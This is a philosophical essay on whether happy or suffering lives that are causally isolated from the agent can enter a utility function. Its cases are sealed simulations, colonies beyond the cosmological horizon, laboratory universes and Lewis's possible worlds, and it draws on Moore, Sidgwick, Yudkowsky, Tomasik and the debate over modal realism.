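# Whether Causally Isolated Simulations and Distant Worlds Can Matter to a Utility Function

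## What the question asks

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Most work on utility functions concerns outcomes that the agent will live through or could at least observe, such as income, health or the welfare of other people. A smaller literature concerns lives and worlds that are causally isolated, meaning that they cannot exchange signals or influence with the agent's surroundings, at least after they are created. Examples include a happy life in a computer simulation whose results nobody ever reads, and a civilisation so far away that its light will never arrive here. Some writers hold that a happy life of this kind is good simply because it exists. Others hold that only what happens in one's own world should count, or only what one brings about.

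### Utility functions and their domains

Let S be a set of options and u a function that assigns a number to each option in S. The function represents an agent's preferences when, for any two options A and B in S, u(A) ≤ u(B) exactly if the agent finds B at least as good as A. *Decision Theory* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015) explains that such a function exists for any finite S if the preferences meet two conditions. The agent must be able to compare every pair of options (completeness). And an agent who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, must find C at least as good as A (transitivity). Neither condition restricts where the things in an option are or requires that the agent could ever check on them.

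The set S is the function's domain, the collection of things it takes as input. Choosing a domain is a separate step from choosing values. Two people may agree that a happy life is worth one point and still disagree about whether to count lives in their town, on Earth, or anywhere. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, an essay on formal agents, gives the example of a "glider maximizer". This agent lives inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, and it values gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. Its original utility function counts the gliders inside its forward light cone, the region of space and time that it can influence. The essay then extends the function's domain, without changing what the agent values, so that the agent looks for appearances of the Game of Life in a wider multiverse and counts the gliders there.

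A utility function can take a complete description of everything that exists as its input and still express a narrow concern. If someone cares only about Earth, their function assigns the same number to any two descriptions that agree about Earth. The question here is which differences between outcomes can change that number.

Decision theorists have not settled what an outcome is. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, the best known in economics, separates outcomes (the good or bad happenings that matter to an agent) from states (the features of the world that the agent cannot control). An unreachable inhabited galaxy looks like part of the state, since nobody here controls it. But for an agent who values its inhabitants, it also belongs in the outcome, because Savage's theory requires outcomes to be specific in every way that bears on their evaluation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's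 *Causal Decision Theory* lists three candidates for an act's outcome: a whole possible world, everything that comes after the act, or only what the act causes. Allan Gibbard and William Harper raised the third option, which makes decision problems easier to handle, but the entry cautions that outcomes must include every relevant consideration. The dispute is over whether an unreachable galaxy is a relevant consideration, so limiting outcomes to what the act causes is not a neutral starting point.

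### Three kinds of isolation

A sealed simulation on local hardware is the nearest case. A computer runs it, nobody reads the output, and somebody later wipes the machine. The sealing cuts off information, since nothing that happens to the inhabitants leaves a trace that anyone will find. The machine is still physically connected to its surroundings. It draws current and warms the room, and an operator can pull the plug. In a comment on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008), one reader imagined someone shutting a person in a black box programmed to torture that person for fifty years and then destroy all the evidence. The reader could no more interact with the victim than with a photon leaving the galaxy, but still gave the box a definite negative value.

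The stipulation that nobody uses the simulation matters because even isolated things can be useful. *What value extra copies*, a poll on the forum LessWrong, asked how much labour people would do to create copies of themselves that never interact with anyone outside. One respondent pointed out that a copy in a neighbouring galaxy might serve as a backup in case of a gamma-ray burst. That is a reason to want the copy whether or not its existence is good in itself.

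The next case is a universe that one can create but never contact again. Yudkowsky's essay describes a similar case, in which a spaceship leaves at nearly the speed of light for a distant supercluster of galaxies. By the time the crew founds a colony, the accelerating expansion of the universe prevents them from sending a message back. Yudkowsky asks whether the launch is worth the effort purely for the sake of the people who will live happily there. As a commenter put it, the colony is in the future light cone of the person who decides on the launch, but no later version of that person is in the colony's. The person can therefore affect the colony through the launch but can never be affected by what happens there.

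Yudkowsky uses the example of a photon sent into empty space to answer the objection that a colony nobody can detect does not exist. Well-tested laws of physics imply that the photon continues to exist once it is out of reach, and the claim that it vanishes would need a further law for which there is no evidence. A reader objected that a person who denies the existence of everything beyond reach will expect the same experiences as a person who accepts it, so there is nothing to argue about. That is a fair point about prediction, but it does not help anyone deciding whether to pay for the ship, since the point of paying is that there will be people at the other end.

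Finally, there are worlds that one can neither create nor affect, and cosmology supplies candidates. The particle horizon is the distance that light can have travelled since the universe began, and *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* explains that no causal influence can have reached us by now from matter beyond it. Accelerating expansion also limits which places a signal sent from now on could ever reach. If our universe is one bubble among many, the isolation is even greater. According to *Causal structures in cosmology* (2016), every other bubble is beyond all observational tests unless bubbles have collided.

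### One computer, four ways of scoring

Suppose a computer's owner has enough power for one of two uses. The owner can run a sealed simulation of 1,000 happy lives and then wipe it, or divert the power to a hospital and save 10 lives. Assume that the simulated people are conscious, that a happy simulated life and a saved life are worth one point each, and that points add up. Let W be the points from all the other lives in the owner's world, and D the points from lives in worlds beyond anyone's reach. The choice changes neither W nor D.

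There are then four competing rules. Existence-counting utility depends on which lives exist anywhere, whatever their causal relation to the agent. Own-world utility depends only on the agent's own physical world and has two readings. The narrow reading excludes what happens inside sealed simulations in that world, and the broad reading includes it. Difference-only evaluation ranks acts by what they bring about and leaves out whatever would exist anyway. Its baseline is an idle computer and ten deaths.

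| Rule | Run the simulation | Save the ten | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence-counting utility | W + D + 1,000 | W + D + 10 | Simulation |
| Own-world utility, narrow | W | W + 10 | Rescue |
| Own-world utility, broad | W + 1,000 | W + 10 | Simulation |
| Difference-only evaluation | 1,000 | 10 | Simulation |

Only the narrow reading favours the hospital. If W and D are finite, the other three rules all put the simulation ahead by 990 points, although their totals differ, so we cannot tell from this choice which of the three a person holds. Many readers will feel that the hospital should win, and some of that feeling may come from doubt about whether a program can be happy. If the owner thinks there is a probability p that the simulated people are conscious, the simulation's expected contribution is 1,000p, which exceeds the hospital's 10 whenever p is above one per cent. On the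 narrow reading, p makes no difference because the simulated lives are not counted.

The remaining rules can differ when the thousand lives are in another universe. Suppose the same power could instead start a new universe with 1,000 happy inhabitants, which immediately loses all contact with ours. Existence-counting utility and difference-only evaluation still add 1,000 points, but broad own-world utility now adds none, so it favors the hospital instead. Now suppose the thousand people already live in a bubble universe that nobody here made or can influence. Existence-counting utility includes them as part of D, but difference-only evaluation leaves them out because they exist whatever the owner does.

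| Do the isolated lives count? | Sealed simulation on local hardware | Universe one can create but never contact again | World one can neither create nor affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence-counting utility | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Own-world utility, narrow | No | No | No |
| Own-world utility, broad | Yes | No | No |
| Difference-only evaluation | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of these entries could change under different assumptions. Difference-only evaluation counts the local simulation because the owner starts it; if a stranger were already running the same program and nobody could stop it, the entry would be "No". The row for broad own-world utility assumes that one's own world ends where causal contact ends. The philosopher David Lewis instead defined our world as everything related to us in space and time (our "worldmates"), so by his definition Yudkowsky's colonists would still belong to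 our world after the last possible message.

The local simulation is a physical process in its owner's own world, as much as the hospital's generators are. It therefore does not fit the dispute as people often present it, as a contest between caring about whatever exists and caring about one's own world. Somebody who cares about every conscious life in the physical world around her can care about the thousand simulated people without caring about other universes, provided that the machine really does produce conscious lives. On this case she agrees with the existence-counter and disagrees with a person who shares her loyalty to the physical world but considers only what leaves the box. Because the simulation is part of our world, anyone who defends the narrow reading needs a separate reason for setting it aside.

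The torture box also tests the narrow reading. If the simulation contains a thousand miserable lives, each worth minus one, its value under that reading is still zero, apart from the wasted electricity. A person who would pay to stop the program, knowing that no news of it would ever come out, does not have narrow own-world preferences.

### What a utility function can count, and what it should

Whether a utility function can take isolated lives into account is easy to confuse with whether it should. Decision theory rather strongly supports the claim that it can, but offers little on whether it should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the standard theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate. For example, an agent who ranked worlds by the number of triangular stones on planets nobody will ever visit could satisfy every axiom.

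The strength of such preferences can be measured too. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern did this with lotteries, and their method works for lives in a sealed simulation as well as for holidays. The computer's owner might have to choose between saving the ten for certain and a lottery that runs the simulation with probability p and otherwise does nothing. If she counts each life equally, she will be indifferent at p = 0.01, which means she values running the simulation a hundred times as much as saving the ten. She can make this choice without observing the simulation. Richard Jeffrey's theory goes further, because it lets an agent have preferences over any proposition she considers possible, including those she has no power to make true. In that theory, a wish that the people of some unreachable galaxy be happy has the same standing as a wish for fine weather on Saturday. *Infra-Bayesian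 physicalism* describes one formal agent of this general type, whose losses depend on which computations the universe runs.

Difference-only evaluation fits the same framework, because the description of an outcome can include how it came about. "A thousand people are happy because of my act" and "a thousand people are happy anyway" are then different outcomes with different scores.

The claim that such worlds "can" matter is subject to two reservations. The first comes from economists in the revealed-preference tradition, who treat a preference as only a pattern in what an agent chooses or would choose. On that view, no choice could reveal a preference about a world that no option affects, so the claim has no content for worlds beyond all influence, though it still has content for simulations and universes that somebody could start. Most philosophers and decision theorists take preferences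 to be judgments that explain choices, which removes the difficulty. The second reservation concerns completeness, the requirement that an agent be able to compare any two options. The Stanford entry already questions whether an agent must be able to compare two more people becoming literate with two more people reaching sixty, and a domain that includes everything that exists will contain far stranger pairs. The usual response is to require only that an agent's preferences could be completed without breaking the other rules.

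None of this gives anyone a reason to care about isolated lives. Some decision theorists propose limits on which differences between outcomes an agent may reasonably care about, but those limits come from outside the axioms and need an argument. Two replies to the LessWrong poll confuse separate issues. One respondent held that worlds with no causal relation to him should not influence his decisions. An existence-counter can agree about worlds that nobody can influence, at least in sums like the one above, where D appears in both columns and cancels. But the poll offered to create copies, and a world that exists because of a choice is causally related to that choice. Another respondent gave the copies no value because, by his definition, things he cannot interact with do not exist. That defines the word "exist" but doesn't settle whether it would be good for the colonists on Yudkowsky's ship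 to be happy. An argument about whether anyone should care about isolated lives has to address value directly, as G. E. Moore tried to do when he compared a beautiful world with an ugly one and stipulated that nobody would ever see either.

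## The view that existence itself can have value

### Moore's two worlds

In section 50 of *Principia Ethica* (1903), in the chapter called *Hedonism*, Moore compares two worlds in which no human being has ever lived or ever could. One is as beautiful as possible, with mountains, rivers, the sea, sunsets and stars, all in the best proportions. The other is the ugliest world anyone could conceive, a single heap of filth with no redeeming feature. Moore holds that it is better for the beautiful world to exist than the ugly one, and that we ought to do what we could to produce it.

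Moore was arguing against Henry Sidgwick, the leading utilitarian of the previous generation. Sidgwick had written that nobody would think it rational to aim at producing beauty in nature apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings. Because that claim allows no exceptions, a single counterexample would refute it, even an extreme one. Moore conceded that nobody is likely to face such a choice, that in practice the needs of conscious beings would come before unseen beauty, and that the beautiful world would be better still with people in it to enjoy it. He claimed only that, when nothing better is attainable, the beauty by itself gives us a reason to choose the beautiful world over the other.

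Moore's example excludes only human beings from the two worlds, but Sidgwick held that nothing seems good out of relation to human existence, "or at least to some consciousness or feeling". A beautiful world full of contented deer would meet that condition, so its goodness would not contradict his claim. Testing the claim requires removing every mind from both worlds, including animal and alien minds.

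### The isolation test

Moore turned this kind of thought experiment into a general method. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he explains how to test whether something has intrinsic value, meaning value as an end and not merely as a means. We imagine that the thing exists entirely alone and ask whether its existence would still be good. To compare two things, we imagine each alone and ask which existence would be better. The method shows when something is valuable only for what it leads to, as with a dialysis machine, since a universe containing only that machine would be no better than an empty one.

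To apply the test to the sealed simulation, suppose a universe contained only the thousand happy inhabitants and the machinery that sustains them. Anyone who thinks this universe is better than an empty one accepts that the lives have value even though no outsider knows about them.

According to Hurka's *Moore in the Middle* (2003), the method rests on the principle that a thing's intrinsic value can depend only on its intrinsic properties, the ones it has apart from its relations to other things. Moore did not state this principle openly until 1922. It counts against requiring causal contact, because whether a life can exchange signals with somebody on Earth is a fact about its relation to that person. If the principle is true, that fact cannot raise or lower the life's intrinsic value.

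A critic can reject the principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), some later writers, such as A. C. Ewing, thought that a better theory of value would take certain relations into account. Philosophers before Moore had talked as if a belief gains value by being true and a pleasure is worse for belonging to a bad person. The isolation test cannot settle this dispute, because it removes all outside relations in advance and so cannot show that they are irrelevant. But these examples concern the relation between a belief and the fact it is about, or between a pleasure and the person who has it. They give little support to the idea that a life's worth depends on whether a stranger in another galaxy could hear of it.

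Moore's theory also allows connection to have value. His principle of organic unities holds that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. In Hurka's illustration, two states are worth five units each but their combination is worth fifteen, because the whole has five more of its own. Similarly, two civilisations that write to each other might be worth more than the same two apart. Yet Moore insisted that a part has the same value inside the whole as outside it. On his view, breaking the link would destroy the value of the correspondence without changing the value of the lives at either end.

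### Sidgwick's side of the argument, and Moore's retreat

Sidgwick died in 1900 and never saw the two-worlds example, but his *Methods of Ethics* contains material for a reply. When he thinks of the bodily processes that keep people alive only as movements of particles, he finds it impossible to call them good or bad in themselves, or to care how long they continue. He infers that the goodness of life must belong to consciousness, and only to some consciousness, because life includes pain. If all life were as undesirable as its worst stretches, he would judge any tendency to preserve it bad. He concludes that the ultimate good is "Desirable Consciousness".

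Sidgwick treats beauty and knowledge in the same way. He writes that, on calm reflection, we can justify the importance we give them only by their contribution to the happiness of sentient beings. He adds that ordinary people seem to praise them roughly in proportion to the pleasure they produce. He admits that this second argument is not conclusive, because several cultivated people value knowledge and art for their own sake.

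Sprigge (2000) suggested that Moore was confused about what he was conceiving, and was really conceiving a beautiful world as it would appear to someone. It is hard to imagine a sunset without imagining how it looks, so the feeling that the beautiful world is better may be a response to the imagined view. The same may be true of our reaction to Moore's foul world, since he fills it with whatever is most disgusting "to us".

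Moore soon weakened his view. Later in *Principia Ethica* he conceded to Sidgwick that the value of unseen beauty is "so small as to be negligible" beside the value of being conscious of beauty. The Stanford entry cites further passages in the same chapter where he allowed that it may have no value at all. In *Ethics* (1912), he wrote that it seems as if nothing can be an intrinsic good unless it contains both some feeling and some other form of consciousness. He said much the same of intrinsic evils, which seem to require feeling. Under these principles, if two worlds have no minds, the beautiful one is not good, the foul one is not bad, and neither is better.

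Moore withdrew the claim, though tentatively and only by implication. The two-worlds argument is still worth discussing, but it does not represent his settled opinion.

### Minds that nobody can reach

If an empty landscape has value, it has that value without any mind present. The passengers on Yudkowsky's ship differ because they have minds of their own. A glider in the Game of Life feels nothing, so a utility function that counts gliders wherever they occur requires something like Moore's original claim. Counting happy lives wherever they occur requires only the much weaker claim that happiness is good and that an outsider's ignorance of it does not make it less good.

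Sidgwick's objection does not apply to this more modest claim. He held that a thing has value only in relation to some consciousness, and the inhabitants of a sealed simulation, if they are conscious, meet that requirement themselves. One locked computer might simulate a magnificent mountain range with nobody in it, while another simulates a thousand happy people. By Sidgwick's standard, the first simulation has no value unless somebody eventually looks at the mountains, but the second already has value because the people in it experience their own happiness.

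Sidgwick's account of duty is narrower than his account of value. He favoured having utilitarians take into account the happiness of all beings capable of pleasure and pain "whose feelings are affected by our conduct". This includes the colonists and the simulated people, whose lives depend on somebody's decision, but excludes the inhabitants of a bubble universe that nobody here can influence. Their exclusion limits what anyone could be obliged to do for them, but it does not make their happiness worthless. Hurka points out that an account of goodness should allow for states that are good even though no one can choose them. Sidgwick's definition of the good as what one ought to desire allows for such states, since people can desire things they cannot bring about.

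Somebody might still value simulated lives less than others for reasons unrelated to isolation. Moore thought that admiring beauty that really exists is much better than admiring imagined beauty, and that a life of intense but illusory pleasure would not be the best life. He might have valued a simulated person's admiration of a simulated sunset less than admiration of a real one. But this lower value would depend on how the inhabitants relate to their surroundings, and it would apply just as much if millions of people outside were watching.

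### Impartiality and distance

If welfare is what matters, there is a further argument that its location is irrelevant. Sidgwick held that if my happiness is good, the equal happiness of any other person must be equally good. *Henry Sidgwick*, an online profile, gives the best-known version of the principle, which is that from the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than another's unless there are special grounds for expecting more good in one case. He also thought that a mere difference in time is no reason for greater concern. The same reasoning extends naturally to place.

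Suppose two people suffer equally painful burns, one in the next street and the other beyond the cosmological horizon. We can help only the nearer person, and the exception in Sidgwick's principle allows for that difference. Otherwise, the two cases differ only in where the victims are. Location doesn't change how pain feels, so anyone who wants to discount the distant victim's suffering needs a reason besides distance.

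People who think that each of us may properly favour some lives over others will not accept the premise. In *Principia Ethica* Moore tried to show that egoism, an extreme form of this view, contradicts itself. He argued that what is good "for" a person can only mean what is simply good and located in that person, and that everyone has equal reason to pursue such a good. By 1912 he had concluded that no argument could prove an egoist wrong, though he still thought it self-evident that egoism is false. C. D. Broad described a milder position, on which people should care more about their families and friends, and David Lewis appealed to similar loyalties when he discussed other possible worlds. Defenders of impartiality cannot refute such views from premises that the views' supporters would accept.

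Even so, people's partiality does not ordinarily end where causal contact does. After the last message arrived, a mother whose daughter had joined the ship's crew would still hope that her daughter was happy. She would care more about her daughter than about any stranger on Earth she could telephone.

### The ship beyond the horizon

An altruist who pays for the ship must believe that the passengers will still exist when nobody here can detect them. A sceptic might use Occam's razor, the rule against multiplying entities beyond necessity, to reject belief in people who make no difference to any observation. In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Yudkowsky replies that formal versions of the razor penalise a theory for the length of its description, not for the number of entities it implies. Suppose the shortest statement of the laws of physics is 100 bits long. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible messages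 of that length, so the theory starts with a probability of roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and needs about 100 bits of evidence in its favour. Another billion galaxies that obey the same laws would not lengthen the message, so they would not lower the probability.

A law that made things vanish at the horizon would lengthen the message. If the law took 20 extra bits to state, the theory containing it would start out about a million times less probable than the theory without it. No evidence gathered on Earth could make up the difference, because both theories predict the same observations there.

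One reader objected that a simulation of the world needs the starting positions of its particles as well as its laws, so extra matter can make a theory more complex. Yudkowsky's essay already partly accounts for this by saying that extra particles count against a theory if it has to specify their exact positions to predict well. The objection hardly affects the ship example, because the ship's matter was part of everyone's description of the world before it left.

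Yudkowsky holds that beliefs about places people cannot see still need support, and he distinguishes the "implied invisible" from the "additional invisible". The evidence supports general laws, and those laws, together with the known fact of the launch, imply that the ship continues on its way. The belief that a speck of dust destroyed it, held for no reason, would be an additional belief that needs its own support. A belief that the colonists will prosper also needs its own support, because the laws of physics imply that the ship's atoms persist but do not guarantee that the colonists will do well. Any estimate of their chances has to rest on things that people can test before departure, such as the life support and how well small crews get along.

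The belief then enters the decision as a probability. Suppose the launch would use resources that could save 1,000 lives on Earth, and tests suggest a 40 per cent chance of founding a colony of 10,000 happy people. At one point per life, the launch has an expected value of 4,000 points and the rescue 1,000. If the decision-maker thinks there is a one per cent chance that ships vanish at the horizon, the launch's expected value falls to 3,960. She would have to think vanishing more than 75 per cent likely for the rescue to have the higher expected value.

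Yudkowsky's question about the launch assumes altruism, so none of this proves that the colonists' happiness has value. But his example suggests that the horizon is a strange place for altruism to stop. For years after the launch, people on Earth can receive messages from the crew and be glad that they are well. At some moment the ship sends the last message that can reach us, and nothing on board changes. Someone who valued the crew's happiness until then but not afterwards would have to explain why it had lost its value. A commenter reversed the case and asked whether the travellers, for whom Earth has passed out of reach, should worry that it will blink out of existence during their journey.

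### Valuing what nobody can check

Many people will still feel uneasy about valuing something they can never check. The ship's backers will never learn whether the colony flourished or died in its first winter.

One version of this objection depends on how "exist" is defined, as did one reply to the LessWrong poll. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that existence is a relationship between things, so the photon stops existing relative to Yudkowsky once it can no longer affect him. Even under that definition, the colonists exist relative to one another, and a colonist with a broken leg is still in pain.

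A more practical version holds that it is irrational to value an outcome unless one could find out whether it happened. That would make much ordinary behaviour irrational, since people write wills and buy life insurance knowing they will not live to see the money paid out. Another commenter argued that even prudence involves acting for someone one cannot interact with, namely one's future self. Hunger leads people to bring about a well-fed future self, much as compassion leads them to make a stranger more comfortable.

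The comparison is imperfect, because the future self will know whether the meal arrived and the heirs will know whether they were paid. A defender of the objection could therefore require only that somebody be able to check. The colonists and conscious people in a sealed simulation meet this weaker requirement, since they can tell whether they are happy. The requirement does exclude Moore's beautiful world, where nobody is present.

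The objection is strongest as a warning about error and abuse. A mistaken belief about the colony will never be corrected, and a swindler can invent any number of hidden victims. Yudkowsky gives the example of undetectable demons who will torture an unimaginably large number of people, somewhere nobody can look, if you ever say the word "Niblick". He advises giving additional invisible things no more than their prior probability, which is enough to dismiss most such stories. He admits that exotic cases like this one break the rule in theory, since a large enough number of alleged victims can outweigh any small probability. But swindlers can use the same arithmetic with threats to people within reach, so isolation doesn't cause the problem. Doubts about the colony's prospects are a reason to lower the 40 per cent, but not to value the colonists' happiness at zero if they are in fact happy.

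### Universes in a laboratory

Some physicists have asked whether people could create a universe from a small amount of matter. Brian Tomasik reviews the idea in an essay on his website Reducing Suffering. The idea depends on inflation, a phase of exponential expansion in which the energy density stays constant, so that a tiny region can grow as large as the observable universe. Andrei Linde, one of the founders of inflationary theory, suggested that a milligram of matter in the right state might be enough, and that it would then generate infinitely many universes. Nobuyuki Sakai and colleagues proposed in 2006 that the process could start from a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole. Nobody has found a monopole, and present accelerators lack the energy to make one.

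The makers would lose contact with the new universe almost at once. From outside it would look like a microscopic black hole that gives off a little radiation and disappears, so they could not confirm that the experiment had worked. Linde explained that they could not extract energy from the new universe or travel into it. They could not leave an inscription either, because expansion would stretch the writing until the inhabitants spent billions of years in the corner of one letter. The only way he found to communicate was to encode a message in the new universe's physical constants.

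This makes laboratory universes the clearest practical case of an isolated world that somebody might choose to create. A copy of a person in a neighbouring galaxy might serve as a backup, and a local simulation might yield useful data, but a laboratory universe offers its makers no such benefit. Apart from curiosity and the pleasure of playing god, the main remaining consideration is what life would be like inside.

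Tomasik thinks creating such universes would be very bad. Random quantum processes would set the starting conditions of each one, so among infinitely many of them every possible history would occur infinitely often. The Holocaust would be repeated endlessly, and he assumes that repetition adds to the harm. He imagines a torture victim in one of these universes asking God why this is happening to her, and wonders what answer her human creators could give. He also argues that the happiness of some inhabitants would not justify the torture of others, and that creating a life of suffering is worse than failing to create a happy one.

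The argument depends heavily on these last two principles, because the reasoning that guarantees endless torture also guarantees endless happiness. Without some priority for suffering, a reader could cite the happy lives as a counterargument, although there is no simple way to subtract one infinite total from another. Tomasik also reports Carl Shulman's doubt that creating more universes would matter if infinitely many already exist. Tomasik's intuition is that it would, but he says he could change his mind.

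The science writer Zeeya Merali discussed the ethics of universe-making with Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, for a book published in 2017. Most of the remarks Merali reports in *What are the ethics of creating new life in a simulated universe?* concern computer simulations, whose makers remain in control. Sandberg suggested that if a simulation of health policy accidentally produced conscious people who suffered, the programmers might compensate them by moving them into a pleasant simulation afterwards. He was unsure which version of a person they should move, for example one from before or after a religious conversion. Merali points out that the makers of a laboratory universe would have no control over its inhabitants' well-being, so they could not make amends in this way.

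Sandberg told her that philosophers have reached no consensus on whether to create such a universe. One could refuse if any being might suffer, go ahead if total happiness would exceed total suffering, or judge by the average level of happiness. He thought that every such rule runs into counterexamples. But he offered one reason for hope, which is that intelligent beings tend to change their surroundings for their own benefit, so a universe full of them should be slightly better to live in than one without any. This argument supports adding intelligent life to an existing universe better than it supports making a new one. Justifying a new universe would also require that lives there be good on the whole.

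Eduardo Guendelman, a physicist who worked on the original theory, was untroubled. He compared universe-makers to parents who decide to have a child, knowing that its life will contain pain as well as joy. Both take a similar risk, but parents can feed and comfort their child, while universe-makers could not care for the inhabitants. The public may be less comfortable with the idea than Guendelman was. When Tomasik asked about a hundred people online whether they would favour creating laboratory universes, 62 said no and 37 said yes. The survey was small, and we cannot tell from the totals how many of those who said no were thinking of the inhabitants.

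Tomasik also speculates about how artificial agents would see the matter. An agent with a simple goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, would have reason to consider the paperclips in any universe it could create. But an AI with the current values of the United States military would plausibly be indifferent to other universes and aim only at American dominance of this galaxy. It could be indifferent even if it believed everything physicists had told it about those universes.

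## The view that only one's own world counts

An agent can believe in other universes and still give no weight to what happens in them. David Lewis took this attitude while holding that every possible world exists. His critics replied that anyone who believed in so many worlds would have no reason to do good in this one. The dispute is the hardest test so far of own-world utility, because its supporters have to explain why a real person's suffering should not count if it happens in another world.

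### Lewis's worlds

Lewis's thesis, modal realism, is that for every way a world could be, some world is that way. Each world is a complete universe that exists in the same sense as ours. *Possible Worlds I* (2009), a survey of the theory, explains that any two things related in space or time, however remotely, are worldmates, meaning they belong to the same world. Things in different worlds are not related in space or time and cannot affect each other. Nobody can travel between worlds either, because, as *Modal Realism*, an online introduction, points out, any place a traveller could reach would be in the traveller's own world.

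Lewis posited the extra worlds to explain what possibility is. In his theory, each person lives in only one world but has counterparts, inhabitants of other worlds who resemble them closely enough. "Bush might have lost the election of 2000" is true because a counterpart of Bush did lose. The word "actual" works like "here", since speakers in every world use it for their own world.

*Possible Worlds I* reports that nobody besides Lewis seems to hold his whole theory. The theory is still useful for the question about isolated lives because, if it is true, such lives certainly exist. Other worlds would contain people in every possible condition, as real as anyone here, and no choice could add to them or take any away.

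### The indifference argument

The moral objection to modal realism runs as follows.

1. Every way a world could be is a way that some world is.
2. When someone can either prevent an evil or allow it, there are worlds where a person in that situation prevents it and worlds where a person in that situation allows it.
3. So whatever anyone does, the same goods and evils exist across all the worlds taken together.
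4. People have a moral reason to prevent an evil only if preventing it improves that total.
5. So nobody has a moral reason to prevent any evil.
6. But people do have such reasons. Anyone who can easily save a drowning child ought to do so.
7. So modal realism is false.

Robert Adams (1974), in *Theories of Actuality*, objected to Lewis's claim that "actual" works like "here". Adams thought that the actual is more real than the merely possible, and that Henry Kissinger and the Wizard of Oz differ in more than how they are related to us. He thought our value judgments reflect this belief, since a fictional character's sorrows may move us, but we do not think it bad that evils occur in a merely possible world. If all worlds have the same status, Adams asked, what is wrong with making an evil actual, given that it will occur in some other world anyway? He doubted that Lewis's theory could supply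 an ethically satisfying answer.

J. J. C. Smart, a prominent utilitarian, discussed the difficulty in *Ethics, Persuasion and Truth* (1984). It is most pressing for utilitarians like him, who count equal happiness equally, whoever has it, and so have no obvious reason to leave out the inhabitants of other worlds.

The example of the drowning child comes from Mark Heller's *The Immorality of Modal Realism* (2003), and Cresswell's *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can* (2005) quotes it at length. Righty is drowning, and Roz, who knows that nobody else can help, could easily row out and rescue her. Heller says that any metaphysical theory that permits Roz to walk past is wrong.

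He then adds a second rescuer, Lisa, on a distant planet called Faarov, where a child called Lefty is drowning. Roz and Lisa are in identical brain states, and each woman's decision begins with an electron in her brain. If it goes into the spin-up state, she decides to save the child in front of her, and if it goes into the spin-down state, she decides not to. The laws of nature link the two electrons so that they always have opposite spins, so exactly one child will live whatever Roz decides. Heller thinks that Roz may then have no clear obligation to save Righty, and that modal realism puts everyone in her position. His argument does not require blaming Roz for anything Lisa does. If Roz walks past, Lefty lives, and Lefty's life matters as much as Righty's.

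The Faarov case simplifies modal realism in one respect. Its electrons tie Roz to a single partner, but she has no single counterpart across Lewis's worlds. In infinitely many worlds a woman like Roz saves the child, with small differences such as an extra stroke of the oars, and in infinitely many others she does not. So no particular child elsewhere drowns in exchange when Roz saves Righty, but the total over all worlds is still the same whatever she does.

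Vacchablogga's blog post *Deriving an 'is' from an 'ought'* (2024) cites Heller's argument as an example of mistakenly drawing a conclusion about what exists from a premise about what people ought to do. But the reasoning is valid. If modal realism and step 4 together imply that Roz is permitted to walk past, and she is not, then at least one of them is false. Someone who is surer of modal realism than of step 4 can reject step 4 instead, as Lewis did.

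### Lewis's reply

Lewis (1986) answered Adams in a section of *On the Plurality of Worlds* called "A Road to Indifference?". His reply covers self-interest as well as morality. A woman who wants to live wants to live herself, not merely for somebody like her to live in some world or other. Lewis calls this an egocentric want, because its content is a condition that she wants herself to satisfy. Cresswell compares it to wanting to win a lottery. People who buy tickets know that somebody else will win if they lose, but they still want to be the winner.

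Lewis adds that it is futile to want the whole system of worlds to be different, because its contents could not have been otherwise. A decision will make no difference to reality as a whole, but "it still matters to you", in words quoted in the philosophy forum post *Robert Adam's Indifference Objection to Lewis' Modal Realism* (sordavie, 2004).

Lewis treats moral aims the same way. Other-worldly evils are "neither here nor there", because they are not our evils. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains that "egocentric" is meant broadly here, to include concern for one's family, country or planet. Lewis thought that people need not consider other worlds at all if they understand morality through virtue, loyalty and affection, or through rights and duties. Only a very pure kind of utilitarian, who wants to maximise the good regardless of where it occurs or who enjoys it, has to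 accept step 4. Lewis thought an ethics of our own world "quite universalistic enough", and added that it probably already betrays our particular affections.

The reply can be stated formally. Let P be a complete description of all the worlds. If Lewis is right, every option leads to the same P, so a utility function with P as its only input gives every option the same number. Lewis's agent needs a second input, a pointer that marks which world is hers. Then u(P, a world where the child lives) can be higher than u(P, a world where the child drowns). An existence-counter doesn't need the pointer, whereas own-world utility depends only on the part of P that describes the marked world.

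On the forum, sordavie argued that Lewis cannot easily keep other worlds out of moral thinking. In Lewis's theory, Roz's rowing causes Righty's survival if Righty would have died without it. Whether Righty would have died depends on what happens in the most similar worlds where a counterpart of Roz stays on the shore. Someone who wants to be a cause of good therefore has to think about her counterparts, and sordavie concluded that her concern is not egocentric. But a person can use facts about others without wanting anything for them. For example, a patient choosing a treatment may read how earlier patients fared only to learn what will happen to her.

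Cresswell's more substantial complaint is that egocentrism suits a lottery but is a strange position to take on morality. When people discuss poverty in the developing world, someone often replies that we are responsible for our own. That is a moral position, and many people reject it. Cresswell is not sure that Lewis meant to take it, but thinks a modal realist doesn't need to.

### Other ways out of the argument

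Cresswell starts from a rule that Fred Feldman had defended: an agent should do something if some world open to her in which she does it is better than any in which she does not. The best world open to Roz in which Righty lives is better than any in which Righty drowns, so Roz should row out. The rule ranks worlds by value without any assumption about what worlds are, and Cresswell infers that it works equally well whether or not they are concrete.

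Cresswell then attacks the move from step 2 to step 3, which counts rescues in other worlds toward a total of good things that happen. For a modal realist, "my counterpart saves the child" is just an analysis of "I might have saved the child". So when Roz offers the excuse that her counterpart will save Righty if she does not, she admits that she could have saved Righty, which is a reason to blame Roz. In his view, anyone who insists that the other worlds are further places where children really drown has replaced Lewis's theory with a claim about remote parts of the actual world.

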